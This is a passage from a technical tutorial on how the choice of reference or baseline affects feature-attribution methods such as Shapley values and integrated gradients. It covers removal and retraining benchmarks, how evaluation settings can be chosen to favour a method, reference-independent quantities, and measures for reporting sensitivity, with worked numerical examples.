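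A second test removed a box around each heatmap's centre of mass instead of ranking single pixels, because a pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value. All the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random heatmaps, probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

Blücher and colleagues more directly measured the effect of matching the attribution's fill to the test's. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set of values with all four. The table shows how far each set fell short, on the combined score, of the set whose fill matched the test. A negative number means it did better than the matched set.

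| Fill in the test | Mean colour | Training images | Colours from the same picture | Simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training images | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colours from the same picture | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching fill scored best in three of the four tests and came within 0.002 of the best score in the other. Mean colour scored 0.044 better than inpainting in the mean-colour test and 0.070 worse in the inpainting test. A paper that ran only one of these tests could have recommended either fill, depending on which test it ran.

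Even with the wrong fill, the Shapley values beat other kinds of method. In the inpainting test, their worst version scored 0.40, while relevance propagation scored 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.23. Differences between kinds of method are less likely to come from a match between fills.

Some methods use a removal test to choose the reference. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) describes one that averages over several references. For each reference, it masks features from the highest score down and counts how many it must mask to reduce the output to a set percentage. References that need fewer masked features get more weight. This adapts the references to each input without human annotations, but the masked features have to be replaced with some value, and the weights are likely to favour references that resemble it.

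### Retraining the network on filled images

The usual objection to deletion curves is that the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a test called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The researchers used attribution methods to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If an attribution method has found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly.

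With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, an existing ResNet50 classified 0.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A network retrained on such pictures got 63.53% right, compared with 76.68% on clean ones. Most of the first network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar pictures and not from lost information. This is a serious problem for using a deletion curve to measure what the removed pixels contributed.

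Retraining also exposed an error that the simpler test did not. Hooker and colleagues took artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

On real photographs, gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Integrated gradients used a black reference, and the test replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, so this result is weak evidence about how other references would have done.

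*GANMEX* (2020) used retraining to compare references. It explains why a classifier chose one class over another, using a generated image of the other class as the reference. This reference did better than zeros and expected gradients. But the retrained classifiers also had to tell two classes apart, so the test matched the purpose of the generated reference but not that of an all-zero reference.

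Retraining produces a new network, whose accuracy depends on what information the pictures still contain. Suppose the original model uses one of two nearly identical features and ignores the other. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature, but once that feature is removed, the new network learns to use the second. Accuracy hardly changes, so the correct attribution looks worthless. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* connects this problem to the dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

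Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found another way for information to remain after removal. When two classes share a part of an object, that part may get a negative score for the correct class because it supports the other class more strongly. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so these parts remain, and the retrained network learns to recognise the object from them.

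To address this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest, and retrain only the network's last layer, so that most of the original model stays unchanged. A companion test removes pixels based on the absolute value of their scores. A larger gap between the two accuracy curves means that the method better separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
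|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 30.07 | 30.05 |

A single reference did slightly better than many on ResNet50 and far worse on the transformer, so the choice that scores best on one network may score poorly on another. Cai and colleagues suspect that the straight line to the reference is partly responsible, because the contributions of two features can cancel along it. In their example, (x₁ − x₂)², integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) assigns zero to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output.

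They also argue that a test should fill removed features with the attribution's own reference, since the scores only make sense relative to it. This is a fair way to check one attribution. It also helps explain why integrated gradients won their smaller tests, where it was the only method with an explicit reference. Cai and colleagues had expected it to win on theoretical grounds and took the result as support for the new tests. This is somewhat circular, because they were also using the tests to judge the methods.

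Retraining also biases scores toward heatmaps with solid shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps without using the network or the photograph again. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant of the test.

They suspected that the shape of the removed area affected the scores, so they compared two random rankings on photographs of birds. Retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy when 90% of each picture was removed as scattered pixels, but only 5% when the same share was removed as a single rectangle. Neither ranking contained any information about the model. A reference that happens to give smoother heatmaps could therefore win a retraining test for that reason alone.

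### Choosing the settings to suit the method

If the winner depends on the settings, someone can choose settings that produce the winner they want. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack on the evaluation. They used only settings that are common in the literature, which gave 18 combinations of three fills, three sizes for the groups of pixels removed at each step, and scores with or without normalisation.

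Changing only the fill was enough to change the winner on handwritten digits. Lower is better in this test.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues found that any of the three methods could come first, depending on the settings. But on ImageNet, the plain gradient came first with the usual settings and with those chosen to favour each of its rivals, although one of those choices reduced its lead over SHAP from about 4 points to less than half a point.

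A researcher can do much the same thing unintentionally by trying two fills and reporting the one that gives clearer results, and a reader who sees only that table cannot tell. The attack would work equally well for promoting a favourite reference.

To guard against this, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On ImageNet, this put the plain gradient last of the three methods, although it had ranked first under the usual settings. Averaging makes it harder to benefit from a single convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to average. For example, a list with three kinds of blur and one kind of noise would favour methods that do well under blur.

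### What a removal score can settle

A removal score can show that an attribution is better than chance for a stated fill. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests this on 30 randomly chosen sales histories and finds that removing time points in order of attribution changes the forecast much faster than removing them in random order. The gap between the two deletion curves stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 across five draws of the background data. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular draw, but all five draws were of the same kind of background, and a different kind might give a different result.

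Large differences between methods can also remain when the fill changes. Møller and colleagues scored three methods on a convolutional network by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM (their own method) | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

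The order is the same in every column, but the gaps shrink considerably under blur. Ra-NEM's lead is less informative than it looks, because Møller and colleagues trained it to do well on these curves, using the same three kinds of fill. The agreement on the other two methods is better evidence, but it covers only one network, and the plain rankings in *Back to the Baseline* show that such agreement does not generally hold.

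Choosing between references is harder, because the test has to use either one fill for all of them, which gives the reference closest to it an advantage, or a different fill for each, which leaves the scores without a common scale. In the linear model, the all-zero reference scores 3 in its own test and the reference (0, 2) scores 6, but both give the best possible order. The second score is higher only because the model's output is higher at (0, 2).

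Once someone has chosen a reference for reasons other than benchmark scores, it is useful to run a test that replaces removed features with values from that reference. For example, a climate scientist who wants to know why a year was warmer than the nineteenth century can remove regions by filling them with nineteenth-century temperatures. A poor score would then suggest that the method ranked the regions badly for that comparison, or that the network behaves erratically on maps that mix two periods.

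## What depends on the reference and what does not

Benchmark scores cannot determine which reference to use, so it is useful to know which statements about a prediction hold for every reference. Some provably do, others do only for certain kinds of model, and a small counterexample disproves the rest.

| Quantity | Effect of changing the reference |
|---|---|
| Output at the input, with its gradient and mixed derivatives there | none |
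| Difference between the totals for two inputs | none |
| Zero score of a feature the model never uses | none, with a single reference or marginal fill |
| Which features can interact | none, with a single reference or marginal fill |
| Difference between two inputs' scores for one feature | none if the model is additive |
| Sign of a score | none if raising the feature never lowers the output and its reference value stays on the same side of the input |
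| Totals, ranks and heatmaps | can change even in a linear model |
| Sizes of interaction terms | can change whenever features interact |

Moving the reference from (0, 0) to (0, 2) in the small model x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂ already showed that totals, signs and ranks can depend on the reference. This dependence remains without the product term, when the scores at (2, 1) are 2 and 3 against (0, 0), and 2 and −3 against (0, 2).

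The reference also affects how certain a score is. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) studies models whose parameters are uncertain. In a linear model, doubling a feature's distance from the reference doubles both its score and the score's standard error. A distant reference can therefore make a feature look more important without making the evidence for its effect stronger.

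### Quantities with no reference in them

At (2, 1) the output is 7, and its slopes are 2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The *mixed derivative*, the rate at which the slope for x₁ changes as x₂ rises, is 1 at every input. The formulas for these quantities don't include a reference, so the choice of reference doesn't affect them.

Under completeness, the difference between the total attributions for two inputs also does not depend on the reference. The total for an input x is f(x) − f(x′), so subtracting one total from the other cancels f(x′). The output is 9 at (1, 2) and 7 at (2, 1), so the total for (2, 1) is 2 lower for any reference x′.

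Gradients need no reference because they measure only the effect of a very small change to the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that for an input with a high prediction, this effect may not reflect the reasons for the prediction. Where the output is saturated, the gradient is close to zero for every feature. Gradients also depend on units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times as large, and income may overtake age in a ranking by gradient size.

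Multiplying each slope by the change in its feature removes the units, but the products no longer add up to the change in the output when the feature changes are large. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is amount × price × exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying the slopes at the final values by the changes gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5. The Shapley value with the initial values as its reference gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which total 86.

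### Features the model never uses

If a model's output does not depend on feature i, then Shapley values, occlusion and integrated gradients all give i a score of zero, whatever the reference. Suppose we keep any set S of other features and fill in the rest from a single reference. Adding i to S can change only feature i in the completed input, so the output stays the same. Every difference in the Shapley formula is therefore zero, and so is the occlusion score. Integrated gradients gives zero because the slope for i is zero everywhere. With marginal fill, the same argument applies to each background row, so the average is also zero.

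The proof requires that the values filled in for the removed features not depend on the kept features. Conditional fill and inpainters both violate this condition, which is why an unused column and the husky in the snow could get credit.

With a single reference or marginal fill, a nonzero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature, if the calculation is exact. A zero score does not prove that the feature is unused, since x₂ scores zero against the reference (1, 1) in a model that uses it.

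### Which features can interact

Mathematicians who approximate functions of many variables also compare every input with a fixed one, which they call an *anchor*. They write the function as a constant, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each pair, and so on. Owen (2018), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, gives the formulas for this *anchored decomposition*. The constant is the output at the anchor. The term for one feature is the change in output when only that feature moves from the anchor to its value in the input. For a pair, the interaction term is

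v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where v is the value function with the anchor as its reference. In the small model, the terms at (2, 1) are as follows.

| Reference (anchor) | Constant | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 6 | −3 | −2 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The Shapley value gives each feature its own term and half of the interaction. In the second row, x₁ gets 6 − 1 = 5.

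In an anchored decomposition, every term is zero when any of its features has the anchor's value. Rieger and Wendland state in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) that only one decomposition has this property for a given anchor. But different anchors give different decompositions of the same function, as *Infinite-dimensional integration and the multivariate decomposition method* (2015) notes. For a product of two features with coefficient β, Fumagalli and colleagues give the interaction term as β·(x₁ − r₁)·(x₂ − r₂). This term changes sign whenever the reference crosses the input's value in one feature.

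The reference cannot, however, create an interaction in a model that has none. Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, prove that the interaction term is the integral of the mixed derivative over the box with the anchor and the input at opposite corners, with one change of sign for each feature that decreases from the anchor to the input. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the interaction term is therefore zero for every anchor. In the small model the mixed derivative is 1, so the interaction term is the signed area of a rectangle. This area is 2 for the anchor (0, 0), −2 for (0, 2), and 0 for (1, 1), where the rectangle collapses to a line.

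The same lemma limits the size of the interaction. If both features range from 0 to 2, every rectangle has an area of at most 4, so the interaction stays between −4 and 4 for every input and reference in that range.

Rieger and Wendland also give a general version that needs no derivatives. If a function can be written as a sum in which no term contains a certain group of features together, then no term of any anchored decomposition contains that group either. Each anchored decomposition is itself a way to write the function as a sum, so any two anchors agree on which groups occur together in some term.

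The decompositions may still disagree about a single term. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with all three anchor values at zero, the term for the pair x₁ and x₂ is zero, because x₃ stays at zero while the other two vary. If the anchor value of x₃ is 1, this term becomes x₁·x₂. *Very Low Truncation Dimension for High Dimensional Integration Under Modest Error Demand* (2015) gives the exact condition: a term vanishes if its mixed derivative is zero wherever all the other features have their anchor values. In both decompositions, x₁ and x₂ occur together in the term for all three features, so both show that the pair can interact, though someone who looked only at pair terms could miss this.

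Conditional fill is again an exception. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it produces interaction terms even in a linear model. An example is the model x₁ + 3·x₂ at (2, 1), where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Keeping only x₁ gives an average output of 5, keeping only x₂ gives 3.5, keeping both gives 5 and keeping neither gives 0. The interaction term is 5 − 5 − 3.5 + 0 = −3.5, although the model is additive. The term comes from the correlation between the features, which makes each one partly predictable from the other.

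Derivatives can also miss an interaction that exists. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that networks with ReLU units (which return zero for negative numbers) or maximum functions may not have continuous gradients. The minimum of x₁ and x₂ has the same problem. Its interaction term from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, but its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, because the interaction lies entirely on the line x₁ = x₂, where the slopes jump. The formula with four outputs is the safer test for such networks.

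### Comparing two inputs

People often want to know why a model treated two cases, such as two loan applicants, differently. A natural approach is to compute attribution scores for both against the same reference and subtract one set from the other.

This works if the model is additive, meaning that f(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Sun and Sundararajan prove that only one set of scores is then possible for any method that satisfies completeness, gives unused features zero and adds up the scores when models are added. The function f₂ uses only x₂, so all of its change must go to x₂, and likewise for the others. Feature i therefore scores

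φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).

For two inputs x and y, the difference between the scores is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ), which does not depend on the reference. The scores themselves, and the ranking of features for each applicant, still depend on it.

With an interaction, the reference no longer drops out. The table compares (2, 1) with (1, 2) in the small model.

| Reference | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (1, 2) | Difference for x₁ | Difference for x₂ | Total difference |
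|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 and 4 | 2 and 7 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | 5 and −4 | 3 and 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Using (1, 2) itself as the reference for (2, 1) gives a third answer, 2.5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂.

Sun and Sundararajan argue against the subtraction because it describes a change from one input to the common reference and then to the other input, which reveals little about how the model behaves between the two inputs. They note that it can give credit to a feature that has no effect anywhere in the region between them.

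The function x₁·max(0, 1 − x₂) shows how this can happen. It is zero whenever x₂ is at least 1, so neither feature matters between the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 2), and comparing them directly gives both features a score of zero. With (0, 0) as the reference, however, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.75 at (3, 2). The difference of 0.25 comes entirely from inputs with x₂ below 1, which are irrelevant to the comparison.

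It is therefore better to compare two applicants directly when explaining why they got different results. A common reference still makes sense when the reference itself is of interest, such as the average applicant, or when there are too many cases to compare in pairs. The differences between applicants' scores then depend on that reference unless the model is additive.

### Moving the reference

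For integrated gradients, an exact rule relates the scores from two references, b and b′. The notation φᵢ(b → x) denotes the score of feature i at x with reference b. The rule comes from comparing the straight line from b to x with a path that goes through b′.

Completeness holds on each part of the detour, so the scores on both routes add up to f(x) − f(b). A single feature's score may differ, because the slopes along the two routes may differ. Together the routes form the edge of a triangle. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, use Stokes' theorem to show that the difference between two such routes equals the mixed derivatives added up over the surface between them. For the detour and the straight line,

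φᵢ(b → b′) + φᵢ(b′ → x) − φᵢ(b → x) = Σ ∬ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, summed over the other features j.

Each integral runs over the triangle with vertices b, b′ and x, projected onto the plane of xᵢ and xⱼ. The triangle's area counts as positive if the detour runs clockwise with xᵢ on the horizontal axis, and as negative otherwise.

In the small model, let b be (0, 0) and b′ be (0, 2).

| Route | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
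|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 2) to (2, 1) | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Both parts of the detour | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Straight from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Detour minus straight line | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The triangle has area 2 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the detour moves exactly 2 from x₂ to x₁.

The rule also accounts for the three comparisons between (2, 1) and (1, 2). The triangle formed by these inputs and (0, 0) has an area of 1.5, which equals the difference between 2.5 and 1. With (0, 2) as the third corner, the area is 0.5, which equals the difference between 2.5 and 2.

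It follows that changing references shifts each feature's scores by a constant that doesn't depend on the input if and only if the model is additive. If the model is additive, the formula for additive models gives a shift of fᵢ(b′ᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ), which doesn't depend on x. Conversely, suppose φᵢ(b → x) − φᵢ(b′ → x) is the same for every x. An input compared with itself scores zero, so setting x equal to b′ shows that this constant is φᵢ(b → b′). The triangle's contribution is then zero for every x. If this holds for every pair of references, it holds for tiny triangles around any point in the plane of any two features. The mixed derivative is therefore zero at every point, so the model is additive.

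If two references differ only in a feature that interacts with no other, switching between them shifts the scores by a constant, even if other features interact with each other.

Two nearby references form a thin triangle with most inputs, so switching between them changes each feature's score by nearly the same amount across those inputs, unless the features interact strongly. A black image and a white one form a wide triangle with the input, and much of it may lie far from any training image. The two heatmaps can then disagree because of interactions in a region where the training data did not constrain the network.

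An experiment by Ward and colleagues shows how much such regions can matter. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on 600 points with two strongly correlated features and explained 20 predictions using the training points as references. The Shapley value and a version of integrated gradients for trees both gave the two features nearly equal credit.

They then added 200 points scattered across the whole range to the training data and kept the same 600 references. The Shapley value now gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second, while the straight-line method's attributions changed relatively little. The Shapley value changes one feature at a time, so it evaluates the model at combinations far from the original points. The earlier agreement had depended on what the trees happened to predict for those combinations.

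In some models the triangle rule also applies to the Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the Shapley value matches integrated gradients if and only if the model is a sum of one-feature functions and products in which no feature appears twice. This class includes the small model but not the minimum of two numbers. It is wider than the class of additive models, for which Higgs and colleagues say a match is guaranteed.

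### Transforming the input, the reference and the model together

An explanation should stay the same when someone changes the units of a feature and adjusts the reference and the model to match, and with integrated gradients it does. Suppose we replace each feature xᵢ with λᵢ·xᵢ + cᵢ, where λᵢ is not zero, convert the reference in the same way, and rewrite the model so that it returns the same outputs. The straight line from the reference to the input remains straight, and each point on it corresponds to the same case as before. Each feature's difference from the reference is multiplied by λᵢ and the slope is divided by λᵢ, so their product is unchanged.

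Butler and colleagues checked this on house prices in New Taipei City, with six features and the average house as the reference. Rescaling the features to a common range made the inputs look quite different but did not change the scores. They caution that rescaling can also affect training, so a model retrained on rescaled data may behave differently and its scores may differ as a result.

The reference has to shift with the data, and the all-zero reference did not do so in the digit experiments by Kindermans and colleagues. They also found that averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of the image does not help, since the averaged heatmaps changed whenever those of the underlying method did.

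Curved transformations, such as replacing income by its logarithm, can change the attributions from integrated gradients, because the straight path it follows in the new feature is a curve in the old one. Ward and colleagues point out that these transformations do not change the Shapley value with a single reference, because it uses only the outputs at complete combinations of values, and those outputs stay the same.

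For example, suppose the small model receives x₁² instead of x₁ and takes the square root first. The input is now (4, 1), the reference is still (0, 0), and every output is unchanged. The Shapley scores remain 3 and 4, but integrated gradients gives about 2.67 and 4.33. Two teams with equivalent models and the same reference case could therefore publish different integrated gradients scores because one stored a column in a different form.

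Which features can interact does not depend on the reference, but it does depend on how the features are defined, because transformations that mix features can change the interactions. The product x₁·x₂ equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, so it is additive in the sum and difference of the original features. Ba and colleagues use this idea to search for a rotation of the features that removes as many interactions as possible.

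An example from Sun and Sundararajan shows that the choice of features can change the sign of an attribution. An advertiser pays for clicks on search ads and on ads elsewhere. The price of a search click doubles from $1 to $2, and the price of a click elsewhere doubles from $0.01 to $0.02. Search clicks stay at 100, while clicks elsewhere rise from 100 to 10,000, so spending rises from $101 to $400 and the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to about 4 cents. The old values are the reference. If the features are total clicks and average price, the average price scores about −$2,397. If each kind of ad has its own price and click count, the search price scores $100 and the other price scores $50.50. Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate features more meaningful, since both prices did go up.

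### Agreement over the references somebody tried

Unlike an experiment, a proof covers references that nobody has tested. Suppose an analyst scores x₂ in the small model against (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The scores are 4, 4.5 and 2, so the analyst might conclude that x₂ raises the output whatever the reference. But the score against (0, 2) is −4. A hundred more references would not have shown that the score can be negative if x₂ was below 1 in all of them.

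A short argument can sometimes prove that such agreement holds over a stated range of references. Suppose that raising a feature never lowers the output between the reference and the input. Sun and Sundararajan show that a path method then cannot give the feature a negative score if its value is higher in the input than in the reference, or a positive score if it is lower. The average slope is zero or positive, so only the distance from the reference to the input can make the score negative. In the small model, the slope of x₂ is 3 + x₁, which is positive whenever x₁ is not negative. The score of x₂ is therefore positive for every reference with x₁ at or above 0 and x₂ below 1, including those the analyst did not try.

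Evidence for additivity is similarly one-sided. Goda (2018), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, gives a test that uses only outputs. For an input x and a reference z with d features, calculate

f(x) + (d − 1)·f(z) − (sum of the d outputs with one feature kept from x and the rest from z).

The model is additive if and only if this quantity is zero for every x, and z can be any fixed reference. At (2, 1), the result with reference (0, 0) is 7 + 0 − 2 − 3 = 2, which proves that the features interact. With reference (1, 1), it is 7 + 5 − 7 − 5 = 0, but this doesn't prove that the model is additive, because other inputs would give a nonzero result with the same reference.

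Since nobody can try every input, Goda draws pairs of inputs and references at random. An average over these pairs estimates how much of the output's variance comes from interactions, and a statistical test checks whether the estimate is distinguishable from zero. A clearly positive result shows that differences between two inputs' scores can depend on the reference. A result near zero is weaker evidence, because a strong interaction confined to a small region may add little to the variance and still determine the scores of the few inputs there.

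## Measuring and reporting the sensitivity

Proofs cover only a few properties of an attribution. For everything else, the way to find out how much the scores depend on the reference is to change it and compare the results. The order of the steps matters:

1. Write the question as a comparison, such as "Why did this applicant score lower than applicants who barely passed?"
2. List several references, fill rules and segmentations that suit the question, with a reason for each, before looking at any scores.
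3. Compute the scores for every combination on the list.
4. Repeat each calculation with new random seeds while everything else stays fixed.
5. Report how much the scores vary between repeats and how much they vary between choices, including the combinations with untidy results.

The wording of the question above already rules out many references, such as a loan application full of zeros. Methods with a built-in reference need the same check, because Higgs and colleagues found that different families of methods answer different questions.

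A reference belongs on the list if someone can explain in a sentence why the comparison is interesting, and if there is reason to trust the model at that reference. References that answer different questions need separate reports. For example, a scientist who compares 2022 with the nineteenth century and with the late twenty-first is asking two questions, and a single range covering both results would not answer either one. A range makes sense when the references are rival ways to represent the same thing, such as "a typical applicant" or "no information".

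Listing the references in advance guards against selective choice. Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that such a choice can change which method ranks first in a benchmark, and it can just as easily produce a heatmap that supports a preferred conclusion. Morasso and colleagues would use a single optimal reference, the nearest point on the decision boundary. This suits the question of what separates a case from the opposite decision, but a single reference cannot show how much the attributions depend on the choice of reference.

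The number of combinations grows quickly. Four fills and three segmentations give 12 combinations, and repeating each five times gives 60 attributions for one photograph. Changing one choice at a time from a main setting needs only six combinations, but it can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. For example, an inpainter might restore a dog only when the segmentation cuts it in two.

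Everything not on the list should stay the same. Before saying that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output with the same features, compare their fill rules and references, and measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that scores for a single prediction and scores for a model's overall behaviour describe different things, so a comparison should use only one kind.

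### Separating noise from dependence

Many attribution programs draw random samples, so two runs with the same reference give somewhat different scores. Suppose an analyst runs such a program three times with each of two references.

| Feature | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.32 |
| Debt | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 |

The average score for income is 0.32 with one reference and 0.33 with the other, while runs with the same reference differ by up to 0.05. These runs show no effect of the reference on income. For debt, the averages are 0.30 and 0.11, and runs with the same reference differ by at most 0.02, so the reference clearly matters. With only one run per reference, an analyst might have seen 0.34 and 0.31 for income and wrongly concluded that the reference caused the difference.

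The noise can be far larger than this. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explained networks that predict physical fields, such as fluid flow through porous rock. They compared KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values, with an estimate based on 300,000 runs of the network. When they divided the rock into 64 regions and gave KernelSHAP 1,024 runs, the median correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.999. With 1,024 regions and 2,048 runs, it was 0.08. The reference was the same throughout, so someone who had also changed it could have mistaken this noise for a large effect of the reference.

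Attributions computed with a background set have two sources of noise, because the program samples both the background rows and the orders in which it adds features. Recomputing the attributions with a new random sample of rows from the same population measures noise. Rows from another population are a different reference, even if the program loads them in the same way.

Checking completeness cannot detect this kind of noise, because completeness holds for every order of the features. A Shapley estimate from three orders satisfies it just as well as one from three thousand. Integrated gradients with a single reference involves no sampling, but its accuracy depends on the number of steps along the line. A gap between the sum of its scores and the change in output shows an error. Errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum, so a run with more steps is a further check.

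### Measuring agreement

The three references for the small model x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 1) are enough to illustrate the simplest measures.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score against (0, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| Score against (0, 2) | 5 | −4 |
| Score against (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| **Range** | 2 to 5 | −4 to 4 |
| **Signs** | all positive | one positive, one negative, one zero |

The *range* runs from a feature's lowest score to its highest across the references. Adding a reference can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range is hard to interpret without the list of references used. The range also depends on how the scores are scaled. Many programs divide each heatmap by its largest absolute score before displaying it, which here would shrink the range of x₁ from 2–5 to 0.75–1. The range should therefore come from the raw scores.

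*Sign agreement* is the share of references that give a feature its most common sign. It is 3 out of 3 for x₁ and 1 out of 3 for x₂, so a report should call the sign of x₂ undetermined. It should also count zeros separately, since x₂ scores zero against (1, 1) only because its value equals the reference value. The formula for this model proves that x₁ scores above zero for every reference with r₁ below 2 and r₂ above −3, which three references alone would not normally prove.

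*Rank correlation* compares the order of the features under two references. For d features without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (d × (d² − 1)).

Suppose two references give the same ranking of five features, except that the top two are swapped. Two ranks differ by 1, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, although most readers care much more about the top of the list.

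*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which examines how explanations of one prediction vary between runs, therefore also uses *rank-biased overlap*. This measure takes the share of features that the two top-k lists have in common at each depth k, then averages the shares, giving less weight to greater depths. If the first depth gets a weight of one half and each later weight is half the one before, swapping the top two of the five features gives 0.50 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.98. How quickly the weights fall is another setting to report.

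The *overlap* of two top-scored sets is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two top-100 sets share 60 segments, together they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 segments, so the overlap is 60/140 = 0.43. Some papers instead report the distance, 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.

Whether an overlap of 0.43 is good or bad depends on the number of segments. If the image has 1,000 segments, two random sets of 100 share about 10, which is an overlap of about 0.05. If it has only 150, two random sets of 100 share about 67, which is an overlap of about 0.50, so 0.43 would be worse than chance.

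No single measure of sensitivity is enough. When the reference changes from (0, 2) to (1, 1), the score of x₂ goes from −4 to 0, but the rank correlation is 1 because x₁ comes first both times. Programs often rank features by absolute score, which also hides changes of sign. If two features score 3.00 and 2.99 under one reference and 2.99 and 3.00 under another, the scores barely change, but a report that names only the top feature would change.

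Comparing segmentations requires a common unit, usually the pixel, and a rule for converting segment scores to pixel scores. Suppose one segment scores 0.6 and covers 3,000 pixels, and another scores 0.2 and covers 100. If every pixel gets its segment's full score, the large segment ranks first. If the pixels share the score equally, each pixel gets 0.0002 in the large segment and 0.002 in the small one, so the small segment ranks first. The conversion rule can therefore make segmentations disagree for reasons unrelated to the network.

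### Maps of what every reference highlights

A *consensus map* shows only the regions that score highly, or positively, under every reference tried. It is easy to read and removes regions that appear with just one reference, such as the speckle from a single random image.

But the consensus map also removes regions that the network uses, since one reference is enough to exclude a region. A single black reference removes the black parts of the killer whale, even if all the other references highlight them. In the small model, only x₁ has a positive attribution against all three references, so a consensus map would leave out x₂, although the output is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁ at this input.

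Adding a reference can shrink the map but never enlarge it. Two top-100 sets that share 60 segments give a map of 60, and a third reference may reduce it to 35. An empty map may therefore result from a long list of references or one poor choice among them, so it doesn't show that the network ignores the picture.

A count keeps more of this information. With eight references, the map can show how many times each segment ranks in the top 100. The whale's black fin might have a count of seven, which would prompt a reader to ask which reference ranked it lower. Positive and negative scores need separate counts, so that a segment with four large positive scores and four large negative ones does not look stable.

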